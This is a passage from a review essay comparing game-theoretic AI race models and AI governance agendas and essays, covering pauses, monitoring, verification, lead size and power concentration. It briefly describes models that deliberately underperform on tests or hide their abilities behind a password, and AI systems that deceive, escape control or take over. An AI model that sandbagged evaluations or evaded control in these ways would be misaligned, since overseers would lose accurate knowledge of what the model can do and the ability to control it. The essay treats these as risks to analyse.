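Whether a larger lead raises or lowers the risk is uncertain. In the 2013 formula, a larger lead never makes the leader less safe. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model by Stafford and co-authors, a larger gap raised the risk when enmity was high and lowered it when enmity was low. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the follower's decision to use a risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower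 holds back unless it catches up.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

In the models so far, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this limit to ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interests. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Four variables, which the authors call a minimal set, determine what they do:

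- The capability gap is the leader's advantage over the follower.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1 and works like enmity. A safe loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage.
- The cost of lost control is how bad a catastrophe is, in units where a safe win is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty is how far chance can override the capability gap.

A state that wins after pausing has no risk of catastrophe, while one that wins after racing has a 15% risk. A state prefers to pause when its rival pauses if:

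Cost of lost control ≥ (winner's advantage ÷ 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15 ÷ uncertainty)) × rival's chance of winning − 1

The formula uses the rival's chance when both states race or both pause. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state would pause even if its rival races. Comparing both thresholds for both states produces four "worlds". Both states pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, so each state pauses only if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

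The paper's formulas give these results for a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, a setting the authors label "informed enemies".

| Cost of lost control | No capability gap | Capability gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

A lead can therefore help or hurt. At a cost of 5, a lead removes the need for trust, because the leader will pause whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too. At a cost of 3, the leader still pauses, but the follower takes the chance to overtake.

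Between equal states, a mutual pause becomes stable at a cost of about 1.6. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 ("informed moderate enemies") lowers that cost to about 0.8. Doubling uncertainty to 0.2 while keeping the winner's advantage at 1 ("moderately informed enemies") has almost the same effect.

The paper describes uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its equations one of the two states always wins. The uncertainty variable is the inverse of decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, so it measures how much luck affects which state wins.

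The fixed 15% also sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. At 30%, equal states could sustain a mutual pause at a cost of only 0.6, but neither would pause against a racing rival until the cost reached about 21, compared with 8.9 at 15%. The figure is based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. These surveys are reasonable evidence that the risk is not negligible, but they do not show that 15% is the right value.

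They also argue that governments increasingly see losing control as costly, citing open letters, polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the new government safety institutes. This evidence shows rising concern, but not whether any government puts the cost above 1.6 or whatever threshold applies to it.

### Why a worse disaster may deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion: making the disaster worse does not delay the race at all. Two developers each decide when to deploy powerful AI. In the simplest version, where the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

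First to deploy = chance of safe AI × value of AI − chance of disaster × cost of disaster − investment

Second = −chance of disaster × cost of disaster

Both lines contain the same disaster term, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Being first is better if the value of AI exceeds the investment divided by the chance of safe AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the investment is 1, the chance of safe AI is 50% and a disaster costs 10. A developer will deploy if AI is worth more than 2, but it expects a net loss unless AI is worth at least 12. If a disaster costs 100, the first threshold is still 2, but the second rises to 102. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

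Tan's model disagrees with that of Roussel and colleagues because the two make different assumptions about the effect of restraint. In the Roussel model, a state that pauses makes a catastrophe less likely, because it might win and would then be safe. In Tan's model, if one developer waits, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system. The disaster term would matter again if both developers could wait. Tan's result therefore applies well to the last moments of a race between rivals who have given up on cooperation, but it is a poor guide to whether they could have cooperated earlier.

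A developer that thinks its AI is safer than its rival's is in an even worse position. In the same example, if it believes that its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, the value at which it deploys falls from 2 to 0. The worse a disaster would be, the more reason the developer has to hurry.

Tan also argues that a warning event would not slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs, such as liability for unsafe deployment or a promise to share the gains. This conclusion follows from the equations if a warning only makes disaster seem worse. But a warning might also make safe AI seem less likely. Lowering that chance from 50% to 25% would raise the deployment point in the example from 2 to 4, so a warning event could delay deployment somewhat even without new rules.

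Tan discusses monitoring but leaves it out of the equations. Early in a race, monitoring could show each side that the other is far from deploying, which would remove the reason to hurry. Near the end, it could show the follower that the leader is about to win, and the follower might then deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a promise to share the gains. If the two sides shared them equally, neither would have a reason to deploy early just to be first.

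### Monitoring and the time to respond

In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would prefer to slow down if their competitors did the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why two firms with this preference might still race. In their model, each firm keeps improving its AI until it decides to stop for good. Once the risk of going further outweighs the extra profit, each firm wants to stop, but only if the other does.

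If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by a predictable point. If they find out only after a delay, they go past that point, and the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. With a long enough delay, it can be rational for both to race until disaster is certain.

The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's belief that its rival is rational and not a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, faster monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

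*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that if the risk from racing is too low, detection cannot sustain joint restraint, however quick it is. When the risk is high enough, publishing models' capabilities before release helps by reducing the time a firm could race unnoticed.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two countries could keep to an agreed pause. The follower starts six months behind, and 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader's ideas. Copying slows as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the relationship is:

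Catch-up time ÷ original lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. A follower that gets 80% of its progress from copying has a u of 4 and takes about twice its original lag to catch up, while one that copies almost nothing takes only the original lag. So u measures how much progress each side makes by itself, which is the variable Kokotajlo's correction identified.

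Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret program that starts later catches up faster, even though the gap in AI ability has not changed. Catching up takes 12 months if the program starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later, and 5.7 months if it starts two years later.

The agreement can hold only if the countries monitor each other closely enough to deter cheating, at a price both will pay:

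Monitoring needed = temptation to cheat ÷ time to respond

Most monitoring they will pay for = gain from cooperating ÷ cost of monitoring

In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating while the other side doesn't respond, and 1 from racing. The temptation to cheat is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1) ÷ (2.5 − 1), or about 0.38. The gain from cooperating is 1.5 and the monitoring cost is 27 per unit, so the countries will monitor at a rate of at most 0.056 detections a month. Dividing the temptation by this rate shows that they need about 6.9 months to respond. After month 18.9, they no longer have that much time.

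| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| A country needs two months to restart its program | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Cannot start |

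Security against theft also helps. Halving the rate of copying raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

The general mechanism is more reliable than the dates. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The minimum monitoring would catch a cheater in time in only 32% of cases. The example also treats a temporary lead as valuable in itself. A follower that cheated at the start would overtake the paused leader but still reach the final stage of AI development after the leader did.

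With the catastrophe risks from Gan's own simulation, including an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At first the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating with such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research gradually makes the threat credible. Negotiators still have good reason to limit the growth of computing power as well as the training of new models, because that growth shortens the time to respond.

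### Which variables the equations contain

In the table, "discussed only" means that an author mentions a variable but no equation contains it. The entries are interpretations.

| Variable | Armstrong and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Roussel and colleagues | Tan | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead size | Varied | Varied | Varied | Assumed: none | Varied |
| Takeoff speed | Absent | Discussed only | Absent | Assumed: fast | Varied |
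| Offense–defense balance | Absent | Discussed only | Absent | Assumed: the winner dominates | Absent |
| Number of near-peer developers | Varied | Assumed: two | Assumed: two | Assumed: two | Assumed: two |
| Alignment difficulty | Varied, as what safety costs in speed | Varied, as what safety costs in speed | Assumed: 15% risk in a race | Varied, as the chance of safe AI | Varied |
| Security against theft | Absent | Discussed only | Absent | Absent | Varied, as the rate of copying |
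| Verification | Absent | Discussed only | Discussed only | Discussed only | Varied |
| Leader's intentions | Varied, only through enmity | Varied, mainly through enmity | Varied, only through the winner's advantage | Varied, briefly | Assumed: both sides value control |
| Legitimacy | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Warning events | Absent | Absent | Discussed only | Discussed only | Absent |
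| Diffusion through the economy | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| States outside the leading pair | Varied, only as extra teams | Discussed only | Discussed only | Discussed only | Absent |

None of the five models includes legitimacy or diffusion through the economy, and none has a separate term for the offense–defense balance or for warning events. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to including the offense–defense balance, noting that the term they use for decisiveness represents the attacker's advantage in models of war. Outside states appear only in the 2013 model, and only as additional racers. No model includes a country that supplies chips to both sides or hosts developers who want to avoid an agreement.

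Leaving out legitimacy affects the advice most directly. In the 2013 model, a safe AI counts as a success regardless of who controls it or what they do with it, and the outcome is worse only for the losing teams. Merging two teams therefore appears almost entirely beneficial, because it usually reduces the chance of a disaster. But a merger also leaves fewer people in control of a very powerful technology, and the equations have no term for that drawback.

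## Research agendas for AI governance

A research agenda lists questions that its author wants other people to work on. It can cover many more variables than a mathematical model because nobody has to turn its questions into equations. For example, the agenda that Allan Dafoe wrote at Oxford in 2018 includes legitimacy and AI's diffusion through the economy, which are both missing from the race models. The drawback is that an agenda rarely has to say what anyone should do once its questions are answered.

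### What Dafoe asked in 2018

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) asks what governments and companies would need to know if a leading laboratory expected to develop AI with superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion and strategy within 6 to 24 months. He divides the questions into three clusters and compares them to the problems of building a city. The technical landscape covers what is possible, which in a city depends on things like the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers what competing groups want and how they might harm each other. Ideal governance covers what everyone would build if they could cooperate, like a city's master plan.

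The technical cluster begins with takeoff speed. Dafoe lists several ways in which progress could be sudden, and a small formula captures one of them:

Progress = the smallest of X, Y and Z

Here X, Y and Z are inputs that AI research needs, such as data, computing power and ideas. If Y and Z are at 1 but X is at 0, progress is 0. When X rises to 1, progress jumps to 1 because the other inputs are already in place. Dafoe also gives the skeptical view that AI has so far improved gradually and unevenly. The answer affects the rest of the cluster, because studying the order in which abilities will arrive would be largely a waste of time if most of them arrived together.

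Dafoe offers a scale of alignment difficulty based on cost. The problem is easy if preventing a catastrophe takes 1–10% of the cost of developing the system, medium if it takes 10–100%, and hard if it takes more than that. In the medium range, the outcome depends on incentives. Companies may already have good reasons to be careful, may acquire them after a few accidents, or may never acquire them, particularly if there are no accidents small enough to recover from.

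The table gives an example question for each of the twelve variables. The wording is simplified, and matching questions to variables is a matter of interpretation.

| Variable | Cluster | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Lead size | Politics | Are races more dangerous when the leader's margin is small? |
| Takeoff speed | Technical | Will many abilities arrive at once? |
| Offense–defense balance | Technical | Will new abilities make it cheaper to attack or to defend? |
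| Number of near-peer developers | Technical | Which organizations and countries have the most talent, data and computing power? |
| Alignment difficulty | Technical | How much time and money does safety take, and at what stage? |
| Security against theft | Politics | Could a leader keep its lead by closing off its research? |
| Verification | Technical | Can outsiders check that a developer is following a safety policy? |
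| Leader's intentions | Politics | Does it matter which country the leader is in, or who governs it? |
| Legitimacy | Ideal governance | Who is entitled to make which decisions, and by what voting rules? |
| Warning events | Politics | What could start or speed up a race, as Sputnik did? |
| Diffusion through the economy | Technical | How much does a system cost to run, compared with developing it? |
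| States outside the leading pair | Politics | Can a country like Canada keep the returns on its AI investments? |

The entry for theft is the weakest because Dafoe asks about secrecy and "insecure compute" (computers that someone else could seize), but not about how hard it would be to copy a trained model.

Much of the politics cluster anticipates the essays about winning an AI race that appeared from 2024 onward. Dafoe asked when governments would take control of AI research, whether a state could hold a lead better than a company, and what alliances might form. His discussion of Sputnik is more useful than the usual comparison because it notes that US intelligence agencies already knew about Soviet progress and that the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the satellite was unimportant. Public alarm still changed US technology policy within months. A strategy that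 relies on a warning event to build support for caution therefore has to account for the possibility that the same event might build support for racing.

Dafoe was also cautious about the idea that a small lead makes a race more dangerous. He called it plausible and important, but asked whether it was robust and cited a model in which competition is fiercest when the rivals are far apart. Later work by Stafford and colleagues supports his caution, since a larger lead raised the risk in some of their cases.

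### Where the questions connect

One early reader commented that most of the agenda's sections only list interesting questions, but that the pages on avoiding arms races also organize the subject. Both points seem fair.

In those pages, Dafoe suggests that countries are more likely to cooperate on AI under six conditions:

- Both sides see a strong interest in reaching an agreement.
- They trust each other in other matters.
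- They agree on what would count as compliance.
- Anyone can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly.
- A country that keeps the agreement does not risk much if the other side cheats.
- Neither side has much to gain by cheating.

He thought that AI did worse than other technologies on the last four. It might do better on shared interest if both sides came to see an unrestricted race as a threat to their existence. He also saw trust as a point in AI's favor, because relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative compared with relations between rivals in earlier arms races. That judgment is much less convincing now that the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

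The risk from cheating is low if a cheater needs a long time to get ahead, defense is easier than attack, and AI will predictably stay below the most dangerous level for a while. Verification can therefore be slower when takeoff is slow or defense is strong. Gan later modeled part of this idea with an equation in which the monitoring countries need depends on how long they have to respond.

Dafoe then describes four kinds of international agency. A safety agency would set standards, and he considers it feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. An agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or the World Trade Organization would also check compliance and authorize sanctions. A stronger body could enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would have a monopoly on developing dangerous AI. But he doesn't match the agencies to the conditions, so a government that found checking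 easy but trust low would not learn which agency to propose.

Another passage in the technical cluster combines how much performance a developer must give up for safety with how much a small advantage in performance is worth. The world can probably manage without radical new institutions if both are low, but it may need more extreme measures if either is high. Three of the four combinations are therefore difficult, so evidence that safety requires little loss of performance would not be enough by itself to justify relaxing.

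In the preface, Dafoe warns readers not to expect strong advice about which work to prioritize, because he wanted researchers to specialize in different questions. His later slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, add a fourth cluster, policy, for turning long-term goals into near-term actions. One idea is a windfall clause, in which companies promise to share profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity. A company could adopt this clause before most of the other questions are answered.

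### Which problems can wait for better AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) starts from the view that takeoff will probably be fast enough for AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the AI total is comparable to the human total, overall research effort will grow much faster than it does now.

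Institutions would not speed up to match. If the events of the last century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum.

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a "grand challenge" as a development that people could handle well or badly, with large consequences. To qualify, decisions about it must change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference between immediate, painless human extinction and the best outcome that people could achieve together. Nobody can measure such a change, but they deliberately set the threshold low. A technology that might let a dictatorship permanently seize 1% of all resources could qualify, even though humanity would survive.

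MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a problem can wait only if it will arise after superintelligence is available to help, and if no important opportunity to deal with it will close before then. They are replying to the many people who expect superintelligence and think that only alignment needs attention now, because nothing else will matter if alignment fails and AI takes over, and aligned AI can solve the remaining problems if it succeeds. The table applies MacAskill and Moorhouse's test to eight of their ten challenges.

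| Grand challenge | Example | Why it may not be able to wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with the wrong goals disempower people | Arises early |
| Highly destructive technologies | Engineered diseases or swarms of tiny drones | Arises early |
| Concentration of power | A leader commands a robot army that never disobeys | Arises early, and opportunities close early |
| Value lock-in | A regime keeps copying a perfectly loyal AI | Opportunities close early |
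| Digital minds | AI systems may be conscious but have no legal protection | Opportunities close early |
| Space governance | The first country to reach new resources keeps them | Opportunities close early |
| New competitive pressures | Reckless countries outgrow careful ones | Opportunities close early |
| Epistemic disruption | AI makes false claims very persuasive | Arises early |

The other two challenges are abundance, which means making sure that people get the benefits, and challenges nobody has thought of yet. Some narrower problems can wait. Nanotechnology and technology for changing people's preferences will probably come late, so preparing for them now has limited value, although a few experts would still be useful.

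The best argument for acting early is that once a race is over, the winner has no reason to sign an agreement to share power. Before anyone knows who will win, the United States and China could both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting everything.

This fits awkwardly with another of the paper's proposals, that a leading power such as the United States and its allies should build a strong lead so that they can slow down when progress is fastest. A larger lead gives them more time to be careful, but it also makes them more confident of winning and so less interested in sharing. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leader promise in advance to share power and benefits, though they admit that making the promise credible would be very hard.

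### Power concentration, lock-in and digital minds

Dafoe had already warned that autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people without the consent of military officers. MacAskill and Moorhouse extend this worry to officials and police, and add economic routes to power. In one toy example, the size of an economy at time t is e^(t²), which grows faster than exponentially, and the leader is one unit of time ahead of the follower. The leader's economy is then e^(2t+1) times as large as the follower's, or about 20 times as large when t is 1 and 150 times when t is 2. With ordinary exponential growth, this ratio would stay constant.

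Merging teams also concentrates power, a drawback that the 2013 race model leaves out. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this objection to a single AI project but do not say how to weigh it against the danger of a race.

Value lock-in determines how long a mistake lasts. Today's dictators grow old and their supporters change sides, but a regime could store a loyal AI system and replace its workforce with copies indefinitely. If lock-in is possible, the intentions of whoever leads at the critical time matter far more, because later generations could not undo the damage.

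Dafoe's agenda omits digital minds. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, some ways of controlling them may be wrong. Giving them rights might reduce their incentive to deceive people or seize power, because they could pursue their goals openly, but it could also make it easier for them to take over. The case for research now is convincing even for readers who doubt that AI will be conscious, because companies will have commercial reasons to design systems that deny being conscious.

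### Four scenarios and what separates them

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists about 400 research questions. It organizes them around four scenarios, which differ mainly in what holds back dangerous AI. In the table, "bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or a stable global dictatorship.

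| Scenario | What holds back dangerous AI | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | An international agreement | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | US dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Very little | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Fear of attack by rivals | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

An Off Switch is the legal, technical and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI worldwide. Governments would use it to impose a Halt, which could last for decades. The sabotage scenario is similar to MAIM, the deterrence strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

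Each scenario works only under certain conditions. A national project needs a lasting US lead and AI that is both aligned and powerful enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. Light-Touch needs defenses that keep up with attacks, which Barnett and Scher doubt is possible for biological weapons. Sabotage works only if security is good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough for rival states to see what is going on. A Halt needs broad political support and a way to check that nobody is cheating.

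The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and they rate the Halt at least as good as every alternative on every risk. It would still rank first without the column for loss of control, so alignment difficulty does not affect the ranking, even though fear of losing control is their main reason for wanting a Halt. The choice could depend on how likely each scenario is to work. A reader who thinks governments will almost certainly never agree to a Halt might reasonably spend more effort on making a national project safer, and Barnett and Scher include questions about that too.

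Barnett and Scher are most specific about the size of the United States' lead. If the lead is large enough, the United States could begin by pausing alone and use the time to negotiate. A costly pause might also convince other countries that it takes the danger seriously. If the lead is small, China has to pause at the same time. Barnett and Scher do not say how many months of lead would be enough, but they ask how much time the pause would need to provide.

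The lead is hard to measure. A developer can train a model to hide its abilities from anyone who lacks a password, and a model may deliberately do badly on a test. Barnett and Scher therefore suggest watching chip production, data centers and whether researchers have stopped publishing, as well as test results. A government that relied only on published test scores could wrongly conclude that it was ahead and pause AI development alone.

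### From questions about verification to a draft agreement

Most of the agenda's questions about verification concern AI chips. Dangerous training currently needs many chips, which are hard to hide in large numbers and are made by only a few companies. Inspectors could visit data centers, and special hardware might show what the chips are doing without revealing company secrets. Barnett and Scher also ask about breakout time, which is how long a country would need to secretly build chips or data centers after deciding to cheat.

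Better algorithms would make all of this harder, because they reduce the number of chips that dangerous AI requires. Barnett and Scher ask how governments could discourage research on such algorithms. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest nearly the opposite, arguing that faster algorithmic progress now would use up improvements that might otherwise arrive all at once during an intelligence explosion.

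Which advice is better depends largely on whether a verified halt is achievable. If it is, better algorithms will make the halt harder to enforce. If it is not, the case for spreading out progress that will happen anyway is stronger, though this also brings dangerous systems closer.

In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a draft international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation developers could use to train AI. Members would verify the limits by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. The agreement would also prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence or makes verification harder. The team thinks the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but says that further advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

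### Choosing a strategy from an agenda

Research agendas are more complete than the race models. Dafoe at least touches on all twelve variables, and Barnett and Scher fill the main gap by asking how developers could protect their models from the most capable states. But Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also covers all twelve, so agendas are not the only kind of framework that can be this complete.

Their usefulness varies more. The invented developer from earlier is six months ahead of its only close rival and wants to pause for safety work. It would learn from Dafoe to ask how long the work will take and how sure it can be about its rival's progress, but not what to do with the answers. MacAskill and Moorhouse would encourage it to negotiate about sharing power while the result of the race is still uncertain.

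Barnett and Scher's agenda comes closest to telling a developer what to decide. If the rival is in China, their rule about lead size leads to the same advice as the worked example, which is to pause alone if the work takes three months and to seek a joint pause if it takes twelve. The developer has to supply the number of months itself.

The MIRI agenda is easier to act on largely because Barnett and Scher had already chosen a Halt. Many of their questions are about how to achieve a Halt or switch to one from another scenario, and the answers would change the method more than the goal. An exception is the question of whether governments can control AI through chips. If they cannot, and no other means of control is good enough, a Halt would fail however many countries supported it.

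## National-security essays on winning the race

Most research agendas leave the choice of strategy to the reader, but from 2024 onward several widely read essays argued that the United States and its allies should reach superintelligence first and use their lead to make it safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, advocated this strategy in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a related strategy four months later and revised it in 2026.

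### Aschenbrenner's chain of premises

The argument in the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" has five premises:

1. AI systems will automate research and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.
2. The country that gets there first will be able to dominate every other.
3. China has a realistic chance of getting there first.
4. Security at American laboratories is too weak to stop China from stealing what it lacks.
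5. Only a comfortable lead gives the winner time to make superintelligence safe.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States must secure its laboratories, keep its largest data centers out of dictatorships, and win.

Kokotajlo's earlier argument that a small lead could be decisive relied on wars in which the weaker side had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner tries to address the nuclear case, suggesting that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could disable them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. This is all conceivable with technology far beyond today's, but he doesn't estimate how many warheads would survive.

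He argues that China can compete by building data centers and power plants and by stealing American algorithms. In 2024, Chinese AI chips cost about two to three times as much as American ones for the same performance. But chips are only part of the cost of a data center, and he expects electricity to limit the largest centers more than chips do. China added roughly as much generating capacity over the previous decade as the United States has in total. He therefore sees algorithms as the main American advantage, one he thinks might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger.

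China could steal that advantage. Aschenbrenner says that someone could explain the key algorithms in an hour-long call. Stealing model weights would be worse, because a thief with a copy of an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion. A thief that also took fewer precautions could reach superintelligence before the country it stole from.

Aschenbrenner's essay deserves credit for making theft central, since most of the race models and Dafoe's agenda largely omit it. A different risk of theft would also change the advice, because his most urgent recommendation would be unnecessary if American laboratories were already secure.

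### The lead as time to spend on safety

Aschenbrenner wants a lead for military reasons, but also because he expects that developers may have to slow down at critical moments, perhaps by delaying six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or moving much of their computing power to alignment research. A country with a long lead can "cash in" part of it to do this. With a two-year lead, it would still be 18 months ahead after a six-month delay, whereas a country with a two-month lead would be four months behind.

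He therefore varies the size of the lead, but he advises extending it whether it is long or short. He expects that with a lead of two months, the United States would race through the intelligence explosion with no margin for safety. By current measures, the lead is a matter of months, which is closer to his bad case than to his good one.

Aschenbrenner holds alignment difficulty fixed at a level that extra time can overcome. A two-year lead would easily cover the twelve months of safety work in the earlier invented example, but not three years of work. A leader that needed three years would need its rivals to stop as well, but he calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful because a country could cheat too quickly. Arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much from a secret program. A country that cheated on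 an AI treaty could gain a decisive advantage if a few months' lead is enough to secure one.

Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once the United States is clearly winning the race. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for rules on safety and proliferation. MacAskill and Moorhouse would bargain earlier, because a sure winner has less reason to share. Aschenbrenner argues that the winner would still have a reason to offer a deal, because it would avert a desperate attack by the losing side. But China would have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce, just when it had most reason to attack.

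He also treats the leader's intentions as fixed. He describes in detail how a dictator could use obedient robot police and soldiers to stay in power forever, and says anyone with superintelligence would face a terrible temptation to crush opposition. He hopes the constitutional system will be enough in the United States. The chapter includes no case in which an American leader gives in, so its advice includes no preparation for one.

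### How Amodei's coalition changed between 2024 and 2026

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposes an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that supported it. Eventually its remaining rivals would be better off accepting the same offer than continuing to compete.

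In that essay, Amodei was hopeful that AI would strengthen democracy everywhere if democracies controlled the best systems. Fifteen months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he was less sure of the democracies themselves. He ranked the actors he most feared would use AI to seize power, placing China's Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies, including by implication his own, fourth. He worried that an automated army would need so few people to run it that a government could get around the usual safeguards.

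Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) added specific checks. Courts or a legal review panel might be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and governments could not use them against their own people. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's. Coalition members would have to adopt similar safeguards, and less democratic countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. The plan now includes the leader's intentions and legitimacy as variables, because it prepares for a democratic government or a company that abuses its lead.

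Warning events also changed Amodei's advice. Anthropic had supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety tests, arguing that nobody yet knew which stricter rules would work. He says the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed that the danger had arrived. He now wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four risks, including loss of control, and the government to be able to block a release. He expects to need even stronger measures if AI becomes more like nuclear material than like aircraft. His plan therefore responds to how dangerous AI turns out to be much more than Aschenbrenner's chapter does.

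The international part of the plan changed less. Amodei still wants democracies to lead and to deny China chips. In the January essay he argues that AI development can't be stopped because authoritarian countries would continue and nobody could make them stop, although he sees some chance of cooperation against biological weapons. Denying chips would slow China for a few years at most. Democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully, while laws kept their own companies from racing each other. The plan needs these laws because a lead over China gives an American company little time to be careful if another American company is close behind.

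Amodei and Aschenbrenner disagree about how long chip controls would delay China. Amodei calls chips and chip-making equipment the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. Aschenbrenner also supports the controls, but he thinks China could build enough chips within a few years and that its ability to build power plants would matter more. If he is right, the controls would delay China only briefly, and most of the lead would have to come from protecting secrets.

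### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

Critics soon objected that the strategy would make the United States less safe. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, says it goes against US security interests whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the most systematic argument. They accept two assumptions that they think the case for racing needs: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed and act rationally to survive. They argue that if both hold, a race is dangerous in three ways.

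The first danger is war. If an American project could soon make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have a strong reason to attack data centers or chip factories before the project finished. The United States could avoid this risk if China did not understand what was at stake, but then China would not be racing either. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but its data centers would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the United States had no time for safety.

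Better security does not remove the problem, because if China can no longer keep up by stealing American work, it may decide that it can only stop the project by force. This is awkward for Aschenbrenner, whose main recommendation is to make theft impossible.

Racing also makes loss of control more likely and more harmful. A system that could defeat any army would threaten its own country if it escaped control. One country could probably get that far ahead only if progress were very fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling each new system. Katzke and Futerman also consider whether a leader could pull away gradually, but they think rivals would notice in time to interfere, or would benefit as the same advances spread.

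The last danger is that a fast, secret project could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. It would leave little room for public oversight, and the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China.

Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman say that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each country if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose p is the chance that the rival holds back. The expected payoffs are:

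Hold back = 10p

Race = 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better if p is more than 1/9, or about 11%, so they argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. They also expect verification to be feasible, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centers and would look different from ordinary commercial AI.

That last claim is the least convincing part of the argument. Amodei reports that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies, and he expects each generation to help design the next. If the models that companies sell are also the tools for building superintelligence, inspectors will find it hard to separate the two. Katzke and Futerman themselves note that control would be harder if algorithms improved or if training were spread across many sites.

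### Whether the winner would dominate

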